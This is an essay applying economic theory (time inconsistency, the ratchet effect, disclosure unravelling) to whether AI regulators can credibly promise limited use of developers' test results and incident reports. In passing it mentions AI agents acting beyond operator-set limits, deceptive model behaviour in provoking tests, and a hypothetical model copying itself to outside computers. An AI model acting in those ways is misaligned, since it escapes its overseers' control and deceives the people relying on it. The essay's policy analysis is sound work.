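# Can AI regulators credibly promise limited use of the information developers disclose?

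## What AI regulators are told and what they promise in return

Governments learn most of what they know about the dangers of a new AI model from the company that built it. Developers test their models before release and give public bodies some of the results, along with incident reports and sometimes access to the model itself. They often do this on the understanding that officials will use the material only for stated purposes, such as fixing a weakness. But an official who reads an alarming result may have good reasons to use it for another purpose. A developer that expects this may look less hard for such results or withhold them.

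While testing unreleased models, researchers at the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published on 5 December 2026, the companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to make public and when (Anthropic, 2026). They are keeping their methods secret. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a rapid move to newer encryption standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies' findings prompted that warning.

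By then, each company had decided how thoroughly to test its model. A model that fails at a task in an afternoon's trial may succeed with better tools and weeks of computing time, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a model lacks a skill or its developer never looked for it. Each company also had to decide what to tell Washington. That was fairly easy here, because the flaws were in mathematics that neither company had written, and a public warning did them little harm. But the findings were evidence about the models as well as about cryptography. A system that can find such weaknesses can help an attacker exploit them, and both companies say they are adding safeguards against that. An official with the same findings could have warned defenders, restricted the models, or both.

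### Evaluations and incident reports

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and the developer, a government body or an outside group may run it. It may produce only a score on standard tasks, but the results that most concern governments are more specific. In the weeks before April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it, and several flaws in the core of Linux that the model combined to take complete control of a computer. Such results show a reader how dangerous the model is and, until the flaws are repaired, how to attack the software. A company official told Nextgov (*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026) that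 Anthropic held the model back from general release and briefed senior US officials before any outsider received it.

Outside evaluators need more than finished results. The European Union's code of practice explains how developers can comply with its AI Act, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the access the code asks developers to give evaluators where the risk calls for it. This may include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, a version with minimal safeguards, details of the training data and the results of earlier tests. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty working days with the model before release. In the United States, developers frequently give models with reduced or removed safeguards to the government's testing centre, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.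 Officials with such access can discover things the developer never reported and perhaps never knew, so the developer gives up some control over what the government learns.

An incident report is a formal notice to an authority that something has gone wrong. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents. These occur when an AI agent (a model that can take actions by itself) does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and that compromises the limits its operator had set. "Notify Government" is the ninth of the guidance's ten practices.

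Under the EU code, as Kodama and Chen describe it, a developer's incident report must give the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns the developer has detected in monitoring the model since release, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks while the incident remains open and file a final version within 60 days of resolving it. Engineers need the root cause to prevent a repeat, but a lawyer building a case against the developer would want it too.

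The industry is already wary of this overlap. The Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI developers set up to share safety information, distinguishes incident reporting from ongoing sharing of information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. In its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum advises against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations. A company that describes a weakness to help its peers does not want that disclosure to count as a report to a regulator.

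Governments have few ways to learn these things other than developers' disclosures. An unreleased model runs on its developer's computers, and most of the people who know its faults work for the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and no settled norms about what companies should publish. Officials can test a model once it is on sale, but any warning then comes late, and the public version has its safeguards switched on. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that the US centre had fewer than 200 staff in May 2026 and that the companies it tests will always know more about their models than it does.

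### Who receives the information

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A June 2026 executive order had called for a voluntary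 framework of this kind. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, the US centre's counterpart, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models by agreement with their developers and has carried out a joint evaluation with the US centre.

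The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives reports under a state law, SB 53. That law covers developers that have begun training a model with 10^26 or more computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

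| Recipient | What developers provide | Voluntary or required |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Access to models before and after release; evaluation results | Voluntary |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Access to models for testing | Voluntary |
| AI Office (EU) | Reports of serious incidents: within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Required; the code sets the deadlines for its signatories |
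| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days; from large developers, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter | Required |

California shortens the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell the appropriate authority, which may be the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a general limit of 72 hours.

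These duties mostly concern events, and a bad evaluation result is usually not an incident. Kodama and Chen point out that California does not count deceptive behaviour by a model in a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must include some of this information in their quarterly summaries. The EU's code goes further and has signatories evaluate their models for specified dangers and report on them to the AI Office before the models reach the market. At the federal level in the United States, though, The Next Web observed that in May 2026 a company that found a dangerous capability could lawfully decline to submit the model for testing and release it anyway. The centre could neither compel disclosure nor block a release, and companies could leave their agreements at any time. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee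 advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law. Even a strict duty to report covers only what the developer has found.

### What officials can do with a bad result

If a testing body learns that an unreleased model can carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help, it can help the developer fix the problem, for instance by showing which safeguard failed and how. It can also warn the people who would be attacked, as the NSA did in December. Developers have little reason to object to either step, as long as the warning reveals no trade secrets.

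Publication is harder on developers. The US centre has published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but anyone can download and test those models, so the centre did not need their developers' trust. Publishing an assessment would be more sensitive for an American company about to sell shares to the public, as both Anthropic and OpenAI were in September 2026. Companies do publish some bad news themselves, which lets them choose the timing and wording. That month OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

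The testing body may also pass the result to other agencies. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in its tests, and CAISI works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Some US agencies stockpile hacking tools for future operations, according to Nextgov, which also quotes a person familiar with several intelligence agencies as saying the agencies wanted both secure code and AI that finds weaknesses in networks. A developer who reports a flaw to get it fixed may therefore be informing an agency that could use the flaw if it were left unfixed.

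The remaining uses affect the developer as a business. In California a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for, among other things, breaking its published safety framework, and an honest incident report could contain proof that it did. Officials can also try to restrict a release, and they do not always need a statute to do so. In May 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to more organisations, according to The Next Web. Finally, a government can tighten the rules for every developer. Bommasani and colleagues count this among the benefits of incident reporting, because reports can reveal where new legal authority is needed. Something similar happened after Mythos, when alarm about that one model helped bring Google, Microsoft and xAI into the federal testing programme.

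None of these uses is improper in itself. A regulator that knew of a serious danger and only sent the developer a list of suggested repairs would have to justify that decision if people were later hurt. Because the regulator has this reason to do more, a promise to only suggest repairs is valuable to a developer, but the developer might doubt that the regulator would keep it.

### The limited-use promise

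A limited-use promise is a regulator's commitment to use disclosed information only for stated purposes. To have a definite meaning, it must identify the body it binds, the information it covers and the only purposes it permits. A testing centre's promise does not bind the NSA or a state attorney general unless the law extends it to them or they adopt it themselves.

A promise of limited use depends mostly on saying that information will be used only for stated purposes, and official descriptions often don't say this. NIST's announcement of its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI lists their purposes as information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities and international competition. It doesn't rule out other uses, and it adds that the agreements leave room to respond quickly to advances in AI. It gives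 companies no assurance that what they disclose won't lead to fines or restrictions.

People easily confuse a limited-use promise with four other protections. One is confidentiality, which limits who may see the information but not what they may do with it. A regulator can therefore keep the information confidential and still use it against the developer in any way that does not make it public.

Immunity determines who may be punished, and for what. A developer with immunity for an incident it reported can still have its launch delayed, because a delay is not legally a punishment. Conversely, a regulator that has promised not to base a fine on a developer's own report may still be free to fine the developer for the same conduct if a whistleblower brings separate evidence.

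Privilege lets the holder of a document refuse to produce it in a lawsuit, but a regulator that already has the document can still act on it. Anonymity works best when many people file similar reports. Five companies do most of the world's frontier AI development, so a description of a model will often identify its maker.

A regulator can keep information secret and still break a promise to limit its use. In an invented example, a developer tells the US centre that a safeguard on its unreleased model fails under pressure, and the centre promises to use the result only to help repair it. Nobody outside the evaluation team opens the file. Some months later, the same team rates models for federal buyers, remembers the failure and marks the model down. The developer loses a contract because of a result it disclosed for repair, even though nothing leaked. Such a rating task is plausible, since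 the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluations in government purchasing, according to NIST.

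## Time inconsistency and the promise of limited use

The team in that invented example may have been sincere when it made its promise. It marked the model down months later because by then it had buyers to protect and knew of a weakness that affected them. Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that is best to announce today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though the planner's aims have not changed.

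The standard account of time inconsistency is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They had set out to show that governments could steer an economy with optimal control theory, a mathematical method for choosing the best action at each moment given the current state of a system. Their solutions fell short of the best achievable outcome. At first they thought this a minor problem, but after criticism from the economist Christopher Sims they concluded that the method was the wrong tool for economic planning. A spacecraft's course does not depend on what its controllers may do next month, but investors and house-builders try to predict what the government will do and act on it now.

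### A plan the planner will not want to follow

Kydland and Prescott's simplest model has two periods. In each, the government chooses a policy and private individuals make a decision. Everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome, which the model represents as a single objective, S. People's decisions in the first period depend partly on the policy they expect in the second.

They call a policy consistent if, in every period, the government makes the best choice available, given past decisions and assuming that it will choose in the same way later. Such a government reconsiders in every period and does whatever then looks best, so "consistent" is not a term of praise here. An optimal policy is the plan with the best result as judged from the start, and it usually differs from the consistent one.

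The difference comes down to one term in the mathematics. When the second period arrives, the government weighs how its policy will affect S directly and through the decisions people have yet to make. It ignores first-period decisions, since nothing can change them now. A planner choosing both policies at the start would have counted them, by adding this term:

(effect of the second-period policy on first-period decisions) × (effect of those decisions on S)

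The term is usually not zero, because people looked ahead when they made their first-period decisions. Leaving it out is reasonable in the second period, when those decisions have already been made, but it is a mistake from the point of view of the first period.

The government in this model is neither short-sighted nor selfish. Kydland and Prescott say they would take discretion away from policymakers, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". The background paper for their Nobel prize, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stresses that the result holds even when the government shares its citizens' aims and no unforeseen shock occurs. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. So appointing able, public-spirited officials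 would not by itself make a regulator's promise believable.

### Flood plains and patents

One of Kydland and Prescott's two everyday examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses, but where any houses that do get built are best protected with dams and levees. If people were sure the government would never build the levees, they would live elsewhere. But they are sure it will, so they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Announcing a policy of no protection does not help, because everyone can predict that the government will protect families once they live there. A law against building there would work. Economists still use the example. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* applies the same reasoning to the US Flood Control Act of 1936, whose works protect 5% of the country's land.

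An AI regulator promises limited use in the hope that developers will disclose information they might otherwise withhold. Kydland and Prescott's patent example is closer to this than the flood-plain case, in which the government makes a threat it will not carry out and people do what it hoped to prevent. Before an invention exists, a government gains by promising the inventor a temporary monopoly, because the promise encourages research. Once the invention exists, the inventor has already spent the money and the monopoly only keeps the price high, so the efficient policy is to let anybody make it. When the Nobel committee announced Kydland and Prescott's prize, Marginal Revolution (2004), an economics blog, described the version for medicines, in which the government grants the drugmaker a patent, waits for the drug, and then revokes the patent.

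Kydland and Prescott note that few people would take that policy seriously. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost to consumers. They treat patent protection as a rule to set in advance and then keep.

Like an inventor, a developer that tests its model thoroughly and hands over the results bears the cost first. The government then holds valuable information, and only its own promise prevents it from using that information more fully. But a limited-use promise is harder to keep than a promise to honour a patent. A patent is a public document that its owner can defend in court, and people would notice if the government cancelled it. An official can break a limited-use promise just by remembering a test result while working on something else. The temptation to break it is also greater, because honouring a patent makes a product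 more expensive for some years, while honouring a promise about a dangerous model could leave people exposed to an attack.

A third example, which Kydland and Prescott mention only in passing, shows how reasonable a breach can sound. In the 1970s some politicians wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies and argued that the tax could not affect decisions the companies had already made. Kydland and Prescott agree that it could not, but companies deciding whether to look for new oil would expect a similar tax on whatever they found, and would look less. An official holding a bad test result can argue, just as correctly, that using it cannot change the developer's past decision to run the test. But other developers who hear this argument will expect their own results to be used the same way, and may run fewer tests.

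### The argument for AI

Applied to AI developers and their regulators, the reasoning has four premises:

1. What a developer discloses depends on how it expects the regulator to use the information.
2. A bad result makes uses outside the promise more valuable to the regulator.
3. When the result arrives, the regulator is free to choose how to use it.
4. Developers foresee this.

If all four hold, developers disclose less than they would under a promise they could rely on, so the regulator learns less.

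Most of the evidence that disclosure depends on expected use comes from neighbouring fields. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) expects AI developers to be reluctant to share stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would legally protect those who report a danger before anyone has fixed it. None of this measures how much AI developers withhold, but they do have room to withhold information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it will "aim to share relevant information" with governments about a model posing a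 serious unmitigated risk, and points out that the developer decides what the information contains.

The law can compel developers to disclose information, however they expect regulators to use it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that drugmakers must admit inspectors to their factories and that tax authorities can demand a company's accounts. California already requires some reports from AI developers. But a regulator can enforce such a duty only if it knows roughly what there is to report. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. *An Economy of AI Agents* adds that AI firms may be able to manipulate what they share, as financial firms tend to game official stress tests. Compulsion therefore reduces the influence of developers' expectations on disclosure but doesn't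 eliminate it, especially where the developer decides how thoroughly to examine its own systems.

Developers also have their own reasons to look for problems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that finding a fault early lets them fix it before it causes an accident or brings in the authorities. This is a stronger reason to test than to share the results.

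A bad result may not always make wider use more attractive to the regulator. The developer is often the only party able to repair the model, so the regulator may need its goodwill more than before, and a fine or a public warning could slow the repair. Some officials will even lean towards forbearance, which means choosing not to act on a weakness they know about. In many ordinary cases, these considerations probably make limited use the better choice. But the argument still holds if wider use looks better in some cases and developers cannot rule those cases out in advance. They are likely to include the gravest cases, where a repair will take months or nobody knows how to make one.

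Legal restrictions already limit the regulator's freedom to choose. The June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity mentions "use, and nondisclosure requirements", according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary. The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing scheme for new models. That offers developers some reassurance, but it leaves the government's other powers unchanged, and a president can amend or withdraw an executive order.

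Freedom to choose could hurt even a regulator with good intentions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which an AI adviser has a similar problem. The adviser knows a fact and wants only to help one player, the defender. Without the adviser, the defender does not risk a guess about the fact, the attacker chooses its best reply to that caution, and the defender gets a payoff of 3. With the adviser present, the attacker expects the defender to learn the fact and switches to a more damaging move, and the defender gets 2. The adviser would help most by committing beforehand to stay silent, but it cannot, because once it knows the fact, telling the defender is always the better choice. Although the game is not about regulators, they face the same difficulty.

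The last premise requires only some foresight from developers. When Kydland and Prescott faced the objection that their argument demanded too much foresight from households and firms, they replied that partial predictability is enough, for instance a general expectation that governments cut taxes in recessions. A developer can form a similar expectation by asking what it would do with an alarming result if it were responsible for public safety. Some companies may still trust a promise they should doubt, because AI developers are in a hurry, the agencies are new and there is little history to learn from.

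### A game with numbers

A simple hypothetical game shows how much distrust it takes to stop disclosure. A regulator promises to use a developer's test results only to help with repairs. The developer then decides whether to share the results for its next model, before it knows what they will be. The chance that they are bad is 0.2. If they are, the regulator either keeps its promise or uses them more widely, such as to restrict the model's release.

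| What happens | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not share | 0 | 0 |
| It shares and the result is fine | 8 | 0 |
| It shares, the result is bad, the regulator keeps to limited use | 8 | 30 |
| It shares, the result is bad, the regulator makes wider use of it | −92 | 40 |

The developer gains 8 from sharing, through technical help and goodwill, but loses 100 if the information is used more widely. Let q be the developer's estimate of the probability that the regulator will break its promise after a bad result. With a 0.2 probability of a bad result, the developer's expected gain from sharing is 8 − (0.2 × 100 × q), or 8 − 20q, which is positive only if q is below 0.4.

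Suppose the developer trusts the regulator at first and shares, and the result is bad. The regulator breaks its promise because doing so gives it 40 rather than 30. For its next model, the developer sets q close to 1 and expects to lose about 12 by sharing, so it does not share and the regulator gets 0. If the regulator had been unable to break its promise, it would have gained an expected 6 (0.2 × 30) from that model and each later one, and the developer would have gained 8 each time. A developer that had worked through the table beforehand would not have shared even the first time.

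Breaking the promise brought the regulator 10 more than keeping it would have. A regulator that expects to deal with the same developers for years may hold back for fear of losing later disclosures. Otherwise it needs a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that either removes the option of breaking the promise or penalizes doing so. In this game a penalty of 11 would be enough, since wider use would then be worth 29 and keeping the promise 30. If an alarming result made wider use worth 400, the penalty would have to exceed 370, and few officials face penalties that large for going too far to protect the public.

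The threshold of 0.4 depends on how likely the developer thinks its model is to get a bad result. If it puts the chance at 0.05, it loses only 5 on average even when the regulator is certain to break its promise. That is less than the 8 it gains by sharing, so it shares however little it trusts the regulator. If it puts the chance at 0.5, it shares only when q is below 0.16. Distrust therefore deters the developers that most expect bad results, which are the results a regulator most needs.

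The threshold also means that the promise does not have to be absolute. Suppose it includes an escape clause that explicitly permits wider use for 30% of bad results, and the regulator otherwise keeps the promise. The developer still expects to gain 2, so it shares the information. The regulator expects 6.6, slightly more than the 6 it would get from a promise without exceptions.

These findings depend partly on the developer having to decide before it knows the result. If it could look first and share only good news, the regulator would learn to treat silence as bad news, and withholding would protect the developer less. Silence has this effect in another game by Mattsson and colleagues, where the adviser reveals that the defender is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker takes silence as proof of weakness.

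The other is that the regulator gives no weight to the developer's loss. If it counted that loss at more than a tenth of its value, it would keep its promise, because it gains 10 from wider use while the developer loses 100. So the game contains a conflict of interest, which Kydland and Prescott's general result does not require. A real regulator might give the loss some weight, but its main duty is to the public.

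### Lies, new facts and new governments

A regulator can break its promise for reasons other than time inconsistency, and a measure that addresses one reason may not address the others.

A regulator that breaks its promise may have been lying, meaning it intended to break the promise when it made it. A regulator with a time-inconsistent plan intends to keep its promise but later finds a better option. The developer suffers the same loss either way. Choosing honest officials prevents lies, but an official can honestly state an intention and later change it. The promise is safer with an official who feels bound by having made it. In the game, an official whose dislike of breaking a promise reduced the payoff from doing so by more than 10 would act as a commitment device while in office.

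New facts are harder to separate from time inconsistency. A bad result is news, but in the game both sides knew from the start that there was a 0.2 chance of one. Kydland and Prescott say that uncertainty is not the central issue, because a plan can specify in advance what to do in each foreseeable case. If a regulator promises limited use even if a model turns out to be good at hacking, and then changes its mind because the model is good at hacking, it is reacting to a case its promise already covered. It would be different if the test showed the model copying itself to outside computers, and nobody had considered this when agreeing the terms. Both sides might well have accepted an exception for it if someone had raised it. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the regulator, on the day it made the promise, would have wanted to bind itself in exactly this case. Outsiders can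 rarely answer that with confidence, and a regulator that breaks its promise can nearly always point to some new fact.

A new government may have different aims from the last one. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the federal government, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the end of that oversight to the political transition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift in federal policy since then, from the safety of AI systems to security against threats such as cyberattacks. This was not time inconsistency, because the government's aims had changed. The new administration also did not break a promise of limited use by ending a duty to disclose.

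The developer still has to allow for such changes, because each administration inherits the information disclosed to the last. Suppose it sees a 0.25 chance that a new government will take office while a bad result is still useful and will ignore the promise. The developer will share the result only if it puts the total chance of a breach below 0.4, so it must put the chance of a breach under the present regulator below 0.2. If the chance of such a government were 0.4 or higher, the developer would withhold the result even from a regulator it fully trusted.

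### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied a related problem in factories, called the ratchet effect. Planners commonly use this year's output to set next year's target, a practice that Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, calls almost universal in economic planning. A manager who beats the target earns a bonus now but faces a harder target later, and so has a reason to produce less than the factory could.

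Weitzman took the planner's method of revising targets as given. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, let the planner revise targets however it liked after seeing the factory's output. They showed that the planner would always prefer to commit in advance, since it could at least commit to whatever it would have done anyway. They suggested that planners don't because factories may not believe the commitment, a new planner may not feel bound by it, and writing down a response to everything the planner might learn takes a lot of work. They thought the ratchet effect went well beyond central planning. Their examples include the efficient typist who quickly becomes overloaded with work and the regulation of car emissions.

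*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole 1985, published in a journal in 1988) comes closest to modeling a limited-use promise. In the model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The firm knows how efficient it is, but the regulator sees only the firm's costs. Laffont and Tirole prove that the regulator would do best to commit not to use in the second period what it learned in the first. They then assume that it cannot make this commitment, mainly because one administration cannot bind the next.

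Without that commitment, they find, no payment scheme will get every firm to reveal how efficient it is in the first period. If one did, the regulator would know each firm's true costs and would set second-period terms that left the firm no profit. Any firm could then do better by passing for a slightly less efficient one, which would cost it almost nothing in the first period and earn it a real profit in the second. Enough firms would do this that the regulator could no longer tell them apart. A partial commitment can still help a lot. Laffont and Tirole cite work by Baron and Besanko in which full revelation becomes possible again when the regulator binds itself only to treat the firm fairly in the second period.

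In both problems, someone withholds information because the other side cannot promise to ignore it. But a factory hides how well it could do, while a developer that fears wider use hides how badly its model did, so solving one problem can leave the other in place. For example, if a developer completes an unusually thorough evaluation in two weeks, the regulator learns that two weeks is enough. It may then expect the same for every later model, even if it keeps every promise about the results, so the developer may decide to work more slowly. The distinction is less clear for dangerous capabilities, because a model that finds software flaws better than any before it alarms officials precisely because it has performed very well.

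Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave as the theory predicts. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects in an experiment that modelled firms and workers, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. Competition may be of limited help to AI developers. Although a company can offer its model to one country's testing centre and not another's, it cannot choose which government regulates its home market. The size of the effect in real companies is uncertain, because Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, show that the tests in earlier studies can detect a ratchet effect where there is none.

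### When the promise needs no support

In Kydland and Prescott's equations, the term the government leaves out is the product of two effects, so the problem disappears if either effect is zero.

The policy people expect may not affect what they do beforehand. A developer, for example, might disclose the same information however it expected the regulator to use it. In the game, the developer does this if it thinks the chance of a bad result is below 0.08, or if it would lose less than 40 from wider use. Anthropic and OpenAI probably had little to lose from wider use of the cryptographic weaknesses they reported. Compulsory disclosure would also stop the developer's expectations from affecting what it disclosed, if the regulator could check that the disclosure was complete.

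Alternatively, what people do beforehand may not affect the outcome. A regulator that can get the information elsewhere, as the US testing centre could with the Chinese models it assessed, loses nothing when a developer doesn't disclose it. Regulators can rarely do this for unreleased models.

In Kydland and Prescott's equations, the government can adjust its policy by small amounts. When it has only two options, as in the game, the problem also disappears if limited use is the better choice even after a bad result. That may be true when the fault is modest and the developer can repair it in a week. It would also be true of a body that could not fine anyone, restrict a release, advise buyers or pass the information on, because it would have no other use for the result. The US centre fits only part of that description, because it cannot block a release but does work with other agencies and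 federal buyers.

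## How developers behave when they doubt the promise

One economic argument implies that a developer's distrust should not affect what a regulator learns. A developer with a fairly bad test result may disclose it even if it expects the regulator to use the result in every way it can, because a regulator that hears nothing may assume something worse. If every developer reasons this way, they all disclose, and the regulator does not need to promise anything.

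Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted them, and the seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If a box has no label, a buyer can conclude it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, so the seller does best to state the true number. Milgrom proved a similar result the same year in *Good News and Bad News*, for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product.

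Suppose each AI model has a danger score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the regulator restricts a model more tightly the higher it expects the score to be. If no developer discloses, the regulator expects a score of 50, so developers with lower scores gain by disclosing. The remaining models then average 75, so developers with scores between 50 and 75 gain by disclosing too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only a developer whose model scores 100 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

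### When silence has an innocent explanation

In the apple example, the buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that this is a strong assumption, because it means the buyer can in effect check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". A regulator usually cannot check such a statement. A silent developer may be hiding a bad result or may never have run the test.

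Suppose half the developers have not tested their models, and the regulator cannot tell which half. Unravelling now stops at a score of about 59. The silent group contains untested models, which average 50, and tested models scoring between 59 and 100, which average about 79. Together they average about 59, so any developer with a higher score does better by staying silent. About two-fifths of the tested models, the most dangerous ones, go unreported. Even if nine developers in ten had tested, roughly the worst quarter of their results would stay hidden. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* traces this kind of model to work by Dye in 1985 and describes sellers with bad news as pooling with sellers who have no news.

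Unravelling also requires that those who stay silent lose something by it. A shopper who distrusts an unlabelled box pays less for it. But the US testing centre cannot block a release, so a developer that stays silent loses little more than goodwill. A regulator that could restrict any model it knew nothing about could put real pressure on developers to disclose, though it would sometimes restrict safe models that nobody had tested.

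What a regulator learns also depends on how much it can review. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman reports the most favourable pieces. The buyer correctly assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported, but doesn't learn how bad the omitted items are. A small testing centre that receives a selection from a developer's hundreds of evaluations is in much the same position.

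### Choosing not to find out

So far, some developers have tested and others have not, without saying why. In practice, each developer decides whether to test, and the disclosure rules affect that decision.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) studies a seller who can test a product at no cost. The danger scores show why compulsory disclosure can backfire even then. If disclosure is voluntary and nobody tests, the regulator treats every model as a 50. A developer that tests in secret can then reveal any score below 50 and keep quiet about the rest. Half the time it reveals a score that averages 25, and half the time the regulator still treats its model as a 50, so its average falls to 37.5. Every developer therefore has a reason to test, and all of them do. The regulator knows this, so it becomes suspicious of silence again and unravelling resumes.

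Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose every result, with penalties heavy enough that they obey. The regulator can then believe that a silent developer has not tested, so it treats that developer's model as a 50. A developer that tests must reveal its score, and those scores also average 50. Testing no longer brings any gain on average, so a small cost, or a particular fear of the highest scores, is enough to deter a developer from testing.

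In Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, testing costs money, and it costs some firms more than others. When disclosure is compulsory, a test is worth this much to a firm:

(average profit if customers know the true risk) − (profit if customers assume the average risk)

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, some firms still test when they must disclose the results, because they gain from setting their prices to suit what they learn. But fewer test than under a voluntary rule, which lets firms keep quiet about bad results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure reveals more of what firms know but leads them to learn less.

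An AI developer could easily be worse off running a test if the regulator will see the result. Suppose a score of 90 leads the regulator to delay a release for six months, while a score of 10 only spares the developer a few weeks of questions. The possible loss is then much larger than the possible gain, so the developer is better off not testing, even if the test is free. A limited-use promise helps by ruling out the largest losses. If the law compels disclosure, a developer that doubts the promise cannot withhold a result, so it can act on its doubt only by not testing. The promise therefore matters more to the decision to test when disclosure is compulsory.

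Less testing is not always a loss to society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that it is socially desirable to require sellers to disclose. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that this result depends on both sides knowing equally little before the seller investigates. If the owner already knows more, compulsory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome. AI developers fit this second case better, since they watch a model throughout its training and have some idea of what a test might find.

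Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that stricter enforcement also has mixed effects, because it makes firms hide less but also test their products less. They model a firm whose test can come out positive, negative or inconclusive, and an agency that sometimes catches the firm hiding a negative result. Their main example is clinical trials, where US law began to require basic reporting of results after scandals such as the one over Merck's painkiller Vioxx. Firms test less partly because the public trusts a silent firm more when inspectors have looked and found nothing, and this trust benefits firms that have not tested as well as firms that have hidden a bad result and escaped detection. Dahm and colleagues find that enforcement often does more good than harm, but that the best policy may leave some information hidden and the largest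 possible fine may be too large.

### Lower penalties for those who report

Regulators can also make disclosure more attractive by setting lower fines for violations that offenders report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that this need not weaken deterrence.

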